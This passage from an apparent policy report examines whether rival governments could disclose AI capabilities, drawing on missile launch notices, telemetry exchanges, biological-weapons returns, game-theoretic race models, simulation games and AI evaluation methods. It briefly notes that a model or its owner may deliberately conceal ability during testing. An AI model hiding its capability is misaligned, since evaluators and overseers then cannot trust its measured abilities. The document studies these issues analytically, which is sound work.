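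A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile launched from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews.

After that scare, the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. A companion agreement extended launch notices to shorter-range missiles and space rockets, and required a second message within 48 hours after each launch. The centre never opened. The two governments argued over funding, liability and taxes, and Russia refused to go ahead while the United States pursued missile defences in Europe. Maloney writes that New START, the 2010 arms treaty, carried these agreements forward, but Alberque and colleagues report that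 the governments abandoned the effort.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow notices between two countries last, while broad and intrusive schemes tend to fail. The record fits this conclusion, but how much the joint centre's breadth mattered is unclear, because the centre also became caught up in the dispute over missile defence.

Narrow agreements can fail too. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, and each has complained that the other failed to announce some launches. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally launched one that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan and took 48 hours to acknowledge the accident. Years of announcing planned tests had not made India willing to report an embarrassing mistake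 quickly. The AI incident channel between the United States and China will depend on both countries being willing to do so.

### The Hague Code and China's practice

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 was an attempt to extend launch notices to the rest of the world. Subscribing governments promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also promise a yearly summary of their missile policies and past launches. The code is voluntary, and only subscribers see the notices.

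The code has 145 subscribers, according to the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), which the United States and 40 other countries issued in August. China, North Korea, Pakistan and Iran have not subscribed. The founders have also complied inconsistently. Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the Americans and others were sending none. The United States agreed to start in 2010, but promised to announce only the majority of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*.

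China argues that the established missile powers wrote the code to suit themselves and that the subject belongs at the United Nations. But it has had a launch notice agreement with Russia since 2009, which now runs until December 2030. The agreement covers missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres that either country fires in the other's general direction. The launching country must give notice at least 24 hours before a launch and send a second message within 48 hours after it. Russia pushed for the agreement because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or northeast, towards Russian territory. Either country may leave two launches a year unannounced. This exemption makes the agreement easier to accept, but it also means an unannounced launch is not necessarily a breach.

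The United States and China have no such agreement, but each voluntarily notified the other of a missile test in 2024. On 25 September China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first test of that kind since 1980, and told the United States and several other countries beforehand. Maloney reports that China gave 24 hours' notice, the same as in the 1988 agreement. A Pentagon spokesperson called the notice a step in the right direction, and in November the United States notified China of a Minuteman missile test.

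In China's next Pacific test, on 6 July 2026, a nuclear-powered submarine fired a missile into the ocean. A State Department official complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). In August the American representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva said that the notice was two hours at most and that some of the countries concerned had received none, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). Forty-one countries asked for at least 24 hours' notice in future, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches*.

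China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had not subscribed to the Hague Code and that its notice had been a gesture of goodwill. The Global Times report *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026) gives no other figure for the length of the notice. Li also said that China had only ever carried out three intercontinental missile tests. That can be true only of tests into the open ocean, since China regularly fires such missiles across its own territory. He also accused the United States of neglecting its own notices, a stronger claim given how late it began sending them under the code.

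Two hours' notice is enough for a warning officer, who only needs to know what to expect, but it is much less useful for clearing ships and aircraft from an area or moving radar ships and aircraft into position to observe the test. Alberque and colleagues think China has avoided a formal agreement partly because it fears helping American intelligence. They called the 2024 notice a hopeful sign two months before the Pacific test of July 2026, which showed how easily a voluntary practice can weaken.

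The United States and China had announced no agreement on launch notices by early December 2026. On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps for managing those risks. American and Chinese officials had last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

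### What outlived New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia stopped implementing it in February 2023, and it expired on 5 February 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that President Trump wants a new deal that includes China, which has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is far smaller.

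The 1988 launch agreement and the agreement on bomber exercises did not depend on New START and remain in force. Either side can leave the launch agreement with a year's written notice, but neither has. Russia said in October 2023 that it was still sending launch notices. In November 2024 it warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, even though the United States was arming Ukraine. Russia did not want American officers to misread the launch.

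There is less evidence since February 2026. Both governments keep most compliance information confidential, and Alberque and colleagues infer that the notices continue because neither side has accused the other of stopping. The inference is reasonable, since each would probably notice an unannounced launch, but a government could complain in private.

### Flight-test data

During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements, called telemetry, so that its designers can find out what worked. These can include speed, acceleration, altitude and the behaviour of each stage and of the guidance system. A rival with suitable receivers can also record the telemetry and use it to work out how much the missile can carry.

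Acceleration is especially revealing. Many long-range missiles carry their warheads on a small powered platform that releases them one at a time. Suppose that the platform and its load have a mass m, and that its engine pushes with a constant force F. Before it releases a warhead of mass w, its acceleration is a₁; afterwards it is a₂. The force stays the same, so:

F = m × a₁ = (m − w) × a₂

and therefore

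w / m = 1 − a₁ / a₂

If the acceleration jumps by 10 per cent, the released warhead made up about 9 per cent of the mass. The number of jumps indicates how many warheads, or dummies, the platform released. Real analysis uses the same principle but has to allow for burning fuel and changes in thrust. The rival would have learned from a launch notice only that something was going to fly from one area to another.

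A country can protect its flight-test telemetry by encrypting it or by encapsulation, which means recording the data on board and recovering the recording after the flight. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, allowed encryption unless it impeded verification. The two sides then argued about which data the other needed for verification. American officials would not give the Soviet Union a list of the data they needed, because it would have revealed what they could intercept.

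The 1991 START treaty replaced that vague rule with a general ban on hiding telemetry, with a few exceptions. A launch notice had to state the type of missile, the radio frequencies it would use, how the signal would carry the data, and whether the test would involve encryption or encapsulation. The rival then knew when to listen and where to tune its receivers. After the flight, the launching country handed over tapes of the data, which the rival could compare with its own recordings.

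START required all this because it limited the total weight that each side's missiles could deliver, and it counted the warheads assigned to each type. Neither side could check those limits without knowing how the missiles performed. START expired in December 2009. New START had no limit on deliverable weight, so its inspectors had much less use for telemetry. Alberque and colleagues write that New START dropped the START provisions but kept a smaller exchange. Each year the two countries shared data on an equal number of launches, up to five each, and the launching country chose which ones.

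Each government chose which flight tests to share data from, which made the data less valuable. It could share telemetry from old missiles whose performance its rival already knew and withhold telemetry from a new one. AI developers could do the same if they chose which test results a rival received. The telemetry exchange ended when Russia suspended the treaty, but launch notices continued.

The full exchange of telemetry therefore lasted only while a treaty limit depended on it. This suggests that rivals may not reveal AI performance without also limiting AI, although one case is not conclusive.

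### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion, and in 1991 they expanded what the exchange covers. A full annual return covers high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and any weapons programmes since 1946.

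Participation has always been patchy. Around 2010, about 70 of more than 160 members sent a return in a typical year. By 2023 the number had passed 100, a little over half of the roughly 185 members. Members have made a political commitment to take part, but they face no penalty if they don't. A missing return is more likely to be due to a shortage of staff than an attempt to hide a secret laboratory.

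The Soviet Union took part in the biological research declarations from the first round in 1987. It was then running the largest biological weapons programme in the world, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The Soviet government listed laboratories in its returns but concealed the weapons work. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. In its 1992 return, Russia acknowledged an offensive programme that had continued until March of that year.

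Other governments could not have told from the returns alone that they were false. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria for vaccine research may look much like one that grows them for a weapon, and the difference is not visible in satellite images. The best physical evidence came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Independent scientists could not visit the city until the early 1990s, when they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

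Some yearly declarations work better. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, even during crises. Each promised in 1988 not to attack the other's facilities, so each has a reason to list its own. A government that declared a secret biological weapons laboratory would gain no comparable protection and would be admitting that it broke a treaty. A government with a powerful internal AI model might also see no benefit in describing it, because its rival could respond by speeding up its own AI work instead of offering reassurance.

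### Why launch notices lasted

| Disclosure | What the rival learns | How the rival can check it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notice under the 1988 agreement | Date, launch area and impact area | Satellites and radars detect the launch | In force |
| Telemetry under START and New START | How the missile performed | Its own recordings of the broadcast | Ended |
| Return under the Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, defence research, outbreaks and past programmes | Very little, without access to the laboratories | In use; a little over half of members took part in 2023 |

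A few people at an existing centre can send a launch notice, and it gives away no design secrets. The launching country would also gain very little from secrecy, since its rival's sensors will detect a long-range missile within minutes. Those sensors discourage cheating too, because a missing or false notice would soon become obvious.

Visibility and ease of announcement don't fully explain which states agree to notify each other of launches. American and Chinese launches are as visible and as easy to announce as Russian ones, yet the United States and China have no such agreement. The difference seems to be how much each side fears that a launch will be misread. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed missiles at each other for decades, and their officers had only minutes to interpret a launch. China rarely tests towards the United States, and American tests in the Pacific do not threaten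 Chinese territory. Alberque and colleagues also argue that China's government sees some danger as useful because it may make American forces more cautious near China. The British government paid for their study, and their account of Chinese motives is partly inference, but it is consistent with China's habit of suspending military talks during disputes.

An AI notice could be as easy to issue as a launch notice, but it would not automatically have the other two advantages. Governments would need a way to detect the activity they were announcing to each other, which is the main difficulty with notices of training runs. They would also need to believe that a rival could misread the activity and respond dangerously.

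That belief can change with technology. China is developing its own early-warning system, and Alberque and colleagues suggest this may make it more interested in launch notices. Once Chinese officers have only minutes to decide what an American launch means, they too will want advance notice of tests.

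## Formal models and experiments on rivals who learn each other's capabilities

Rivals who learn how capable each other's AI is may race harder or slow down. If they turn out to be nearly equal, each has more reason to neglect safety, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. If one is far ahead, neither gains much by neglecting it. Disclosure can also show each side that the other is holding back, which makes it less risky to do the same. Game theorists have worked out when each of these effects outweighs the others, but most of the players in their models are firms or unnamed teams, and none of the players can choose to keep their capabilities secret or lie about them.

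### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

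A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions:

- no team knows any capability, not even its own;
- each team knows its own capability but not its rivals';
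- every team knows every capability.

In each condition they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's lead, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can still win, but only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − Δ, the chance that its hastily built AI works. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

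(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ / e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To win, the follower would have to lower its own safety to just under 0.2, which would also be its expected payoff. It can expect half of 0.4, or 0.2, from losing, so it does not overtake. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could expect almost 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from losing, so it would overtake.

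The chance of disaster rises as the teams get closer. It is 90 per cent when the lead is 0.05, but a lead of 0.5 or more lets the leader be completely safe.

### When knowing more raises the risk

The teams' capabilities are random, so Armstrong and colleagues averaged the risk over all possible values. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
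|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is always the safest condition. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether it is weak or in a close race, the two situations in which it has the most to gain from taking risks. They conclude that more information increases the danger, and they call this an information hazard.

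Secrecy differs from complete ignorance because a developer that tests its own models has some idea of its capability. Disclosure between rivals therefore mostly moves them from each knowing only its own capability to each also knowing the other's. In the table, that change raises the risk in two rows, lowers it in one and leaves it unchanged in one. Armstrong and colleagues note that shared knowledge can be safer when both enmity and μ are low.

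When μ is high, teams' capabilities differ a lot compared with the speed they could gain by skipping precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If two teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close in capability, even if both are strong. As μ increases, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

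The result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins, which lets a tiny cut in precautions decide a close race. The teams also choose only once, so neither can slow down on condition that the other does. They can use what they know only to race, whereas a real developer that tests its AI system may find a fault and fix it. The safety of complete ignorance in the formal model is therefore not a reason to avoid testing.

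Enmity is also fixed in the model, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, disclosure raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, but if it also halved enmity, the risk would fall to 23 per cent. The model cannot be used to tell whether a briefing between governments would reduce enmity at all.

Sharing the prize reduces enmity more directly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge that the winning firm will give part of its profits to good causes. If the pledge covers half the profits and every firm values the donations as highly as its own profits, effective enmity halves, and a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Bova and colleagues also found that firms which sign before they know each other's capabilities rarely want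 to withdraw once they learn them. Disclosure therefore need not break up a bargain, provided that the firms can rely on each other's pledges. Governments would find that harder because no court could make the winner pay.

### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced the rule that the highest score always wins. Their players are two states, and the chance that the first one wins is

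1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher has a 55 per cent chance of winning. If m is 6, it has a 77 per cent chance, and if m is 50 it is almost certain to win.

Disclosure may still lead states to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or to cut corners if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that shared knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6.

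The explanation is how two closely matched states respond to luck. In a decisive race, where luck matters little, each can greatly improve its chance of winning by skipping a few precautions. As luck matters more, skipping them helps much less, so states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability also become more careful, but more slowly.

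Whether this result favours disclosure between AI powers therefore depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when nobody knows which approach will work. AI fits both descriptions, because new models build on earlier ones but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

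They also considered a race in which either state's tests can cause a disaster, not only the winner's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.5 and the two contribute equally to the risk, each state chooses a quarter less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would have chosen complete safety in that case. This version better fits developers who use powerful models internally before releasing any.

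The historical examples support the theory unevenly. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961, when American officials learned that the estimate was wrong, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have rushed to build missiles if it had known how few the Soviet Union had. But they also report that the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after the estimate was corrected.

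Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, fits the model better. Its launch in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up an American satellite project that he had treated as a low priority. South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, though few of its neighbours could have joined one. These cases do not test the model, because the authors chose them to illustrate its mechanisms and could not observe how decisive each government thought its race was.

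Governments may also be unsure exactly how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent, as the two countries are in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). If those countries knew the threshold, a confident front-runner might race because it could predict that it would win. A briefing that revealed how close a country was to a decisive capability could therefore encourage the leader to race, even if it told the follower nothing new about the leader's position.

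### How quickly each side sees the other stop

Disclosure looks more useful when rivals can respond to what they learn. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the leading technology improves.

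If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, so it need not fear falling behind.

Slow news weakens this reasoning. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If news is slow enough, two firms that race forever can each be making the best choice given what the other is doing, and disaster is then certain. For a simple case in which all the rates stay constant, Fudenberg and Koh calculate the news rate below which this can happen:

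ω = rα / (λ − α + β)

The average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped is 1/ω. The rate at which firms discount future profits is r, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits is α, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them is β, and the rate of disasters during the race is λ. In the paper's example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1, which gives ω = 1/15, or a limit of 15 units of time on the average delay. This limit is generous, because a disaster would arrive after one unit on average.

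The limit is so generous because each firm is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other might be a reckless type that never stops. Faster news now makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops.

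As a result, better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better. In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, rational firms may either both stop at once or race forever. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race forever. If it is below 0.6, stopping early becomes possible again.

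By the paper's formulas, this reversal occurs in the example only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 per cent. If those beliefs were accurate, it would rarely matter, because fewer than 2 per cent of pairs would consist of two rational firms and the rest would race to disaster however good the monitoring was. The reversal matters most for rivals who are both willing to stop but badly underestimate the chance that the other is. Other rates would give a different range of beliefs.

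Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the players in their model could also be countries, such as the United States and China. In the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, but a government would find it difficult to prove that it had stopped. It can show foreigners one idle data centre, but it is harder to show that no work is going on elsewhere. Governments can also resume a programme they have halted, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that the limit on how far the firms race no longer holds if stopping is reversible.

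### Capabilities hidden until release

Two months later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allowed firms to slow down and speed up again. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, and the risk of disaster is zero as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of them. The firms can pace themselves by both advancing at speed g, or race at full speed.

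Each firm paces because it expects a race if it stops pacing. That threat works only if its rival notices in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it releases it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead if both race from then on.

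How much the lag matters depends on the danger, which the authors summarise as a single hazard rate that makes racing worth as much to a firm as the actual, changing risk does:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays so well that the firms cannot sustain pacing, whatever the lag;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing if the lag is short enough;
- above (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

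For example, let α be 2, β be 1, g be 0.5 and the discount rate r be 3, which makes the two cutoffs 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. With a hazard of 0.8, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.35, where one unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. The limit rises to about 0.6 with a hazard of 0.9 and falls to about 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6. Disclosure is therefore most valuable when the danger is moderate, because no amount of openness is enough when the danger is slight, and firms can hold back without disclosure when it is severe.

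Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag. Openness makes restraint possible, but only if each firm expects the other to hold back.

This model deals more directly than the others with internal AI models, but it assumes that an unreleased capability brings neither profit nor danger, when real internal models can bring both. It also assumes that a firm releases everything it develops after a fixed time, whereas some internal models never reach the public. These differences suggest that a hidden lead could be more valuable, and last longer, than the model implies.

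Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR that follows research inside the company. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Commitment would be the hard part for a government, since it would have to give its rival reliable information about models it might have good reason to hide.

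### Information that helps an attacker

None of these race models includes one of the main risks of disclosure, that it may help a rival to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman focus on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To trust an agreement, each state has to see enough of the other's forces to be confident that it is complying, but the same information may reveal where those forces are and how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness reassures one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman trace the problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

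Their subject is arms control. A confidence-building measure usually needs less openness than an arms control agreement because there is no limit to check, but a claim about capabilities will not reassure a suspicious rival without some proof. The trade-off also affects what a state can ask for, as the dispute over missile telemetry showed.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else the proof reveals. Proof of a nuclear yield revealed little else, but to prove what an internal AI model can do, a state might have to let foreigners use it, who could then learn about the model's weaknesses and perhaps its developer's methods. To prove that no large training run is under way, a state might have to reveal the location and power supply of its data centres. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or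 destroying a rival's data centres. Under such a scheme, much of the information a state needs to check its rival's promises would also help it carry out the threat.

Disclosure may also affect when an attack seems worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Coe in which a strong state receives imperfect information about a weaker state's weapons programme. In the model, the programme's expected time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence does. An honest briefing on progress towards a decisive AI system could therefore calm a rival if the system is years away but provoke it if the system is months away.

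Even a demonstration without technical details shows competitors that something is possible, which may be enough to make them try harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as a reason for states to keep their technology secret. They also note that a state may want to show its strength to deter rivals, citing the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. If states can choose what to reveal, a rival has to consider why a state is making a particular claim. The race models leave this question out because they assume that all capability information is true and that players can't choose who receives it.

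### People playing at races

Experiments can show how people behave in a race when they do not calculate like the players in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

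The player who had advanced furthest won a bonus worth £2. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the decisions of 338. Most of those excluded had run out of time or failed a comprehension test. The researchers had preregistered two main predictions: that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. Players in both groups chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players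 chose it 64 per cent of the time. One caption in the paper reverses this difference.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their main predictions failed. When both players in a pair had just chosen safe development, each step that a player fell behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113), which left out the player's opening choice. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point in the opposite direction, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. The title therefore makes the effect sound stronger and more general than the evidence suggests.

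A rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. If a player had just chosen safe development and the pair were an average distance apart, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe development next by more than 80 per cent. This result was also exploratory, but it held in every version of the main analysis. It suggests that players may copy the restraint or recklessness they see in a rival, but it cannot prove this, because each choice also depends on earlier events in the race.

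The experiment did not test disclosure, because every player could always see the opponent's progress, choices and accumulated risk. A test would have to hide a rival's progress from some pairs and show it to others. Even then, people playing alone for a few pounds would be poor stand-ins for governments, which have advisers, intelligence agencies and years to decide. The setback in this race also harmed only the winner, unlike the shared disasters in the models.

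Earlier work with role-playing games was more detailed but less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and AI companies. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours of play. An interviewer then used a structured procedure to record what the three senior facilitators remembered.

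They recalled that players often stole AI models or the methods behind them, and that cyberattacks were common. Companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but neglect it internally. Players reached agreements to slow down but found it hard to trust each other, and many deceived their partners. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. When a race split the players into national blocs, the side that expected to lose often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

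The last two observations have conflicting implications for disclosure. Coordination would need some openness, but the losing side could also use that openness to decide when to attack. The games do not show which effect is stronger, because the facilitators did not compare sessions with and without mandatory disclosure. They also relied on memories, and the game starts from a race to advanced AI and is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The game is mainly useful for suggesting what a disclosure agreement would have to withstand. In particular, a government that had stolen its rival's model could test a briefing against its copy, but without a copy it would have to take the briefing on trust.

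## How well an AI capability can be measured and shown to a rival

A test score does not yet measure an AI model's capability as reliably as a yield figure measured a bomb's explosive power. The score also depends on how the testers ran the model, and testers who spend more or try harder often get a better result. By 2026 engineers could run a test in which the tester never saw the model and the owner never saw the questions. Such a test can give a rival good evidence that a model is at least as capable as its owner claims, but it cannot show that the owner has nothing better.

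*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI with the missiles that inspectors checked under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. Those inspectors had a detector that could tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions, and any trained expert could repeat the measurement, but there is no equivalent measurement for AI.

### What a score depends on

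A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a hard task it may work for hours, reasoning in writing, running programs and revising its answer. Testers decide how many tokens it may use, which tools it has, how many answers it may submit, and what software, called a scaffold, connects it to those tools. Elicitation means making these choices so that the model performs at its best.

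Elicitation can make a large difference to a model's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study that gave two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of repairing faults in real software: 33 per cent with light elicitation and 62.2 per cent with more effort. A government that received only the lower figure would have thought the model about half as capable as it was. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about a model's ability describes only one way of testing it if the claim leaves out how the model was elicited.

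In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of a larger token budget. They gave five sets of tasks to six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of the attempts it was told whether its answers were right.

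| Test | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
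| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath figure is also rough because the study used only 12 of its problems, each worth more than eight points. The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam is firmer because it covers 100 questions. The average gain on that test was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they were not. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was right, and most scores fell when they counted only the first or the last answer.

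No single constant can correct the result of an AI test run on a small token budget the way seismologists corrected for the rock under Kazakhstan, because a larger budget raises scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget increasingly understates what the best models can do. In a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

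McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting ability as a curve that shows how the score rises with the budget. This would suit a briefing between governments, because the low end of the curve indicates what a petty criminal could get from the model and the high end indicates what a state could get. But the two sides would still have to agree on the tools, the scaffold and the number of answers before comparing curves.

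Rankings of models may be more reliable than their scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. When the scaffold changed, scores became harder to predict, but the order of the models stayed stable. Two governments that gave their models the same tests might therefore learn whose model was ahead without learning exactly how capable either one was. In some formal models of races, knowing who is ahead makes close rivals take more risks.

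Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Leaked test questions make it look more capable, since a model trained on the questions may remember the answers. A model or its owner may also deliberately conceal some of the model's ability.

### What outsiders could tell about Mythos Preview

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, some outsiders suspected exaggeration. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence. It distinguishes finding flaws in software from developing exploits (working ways to attack through a known flaw). Anthropic had claimed both skills for the model.

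The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they used either results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

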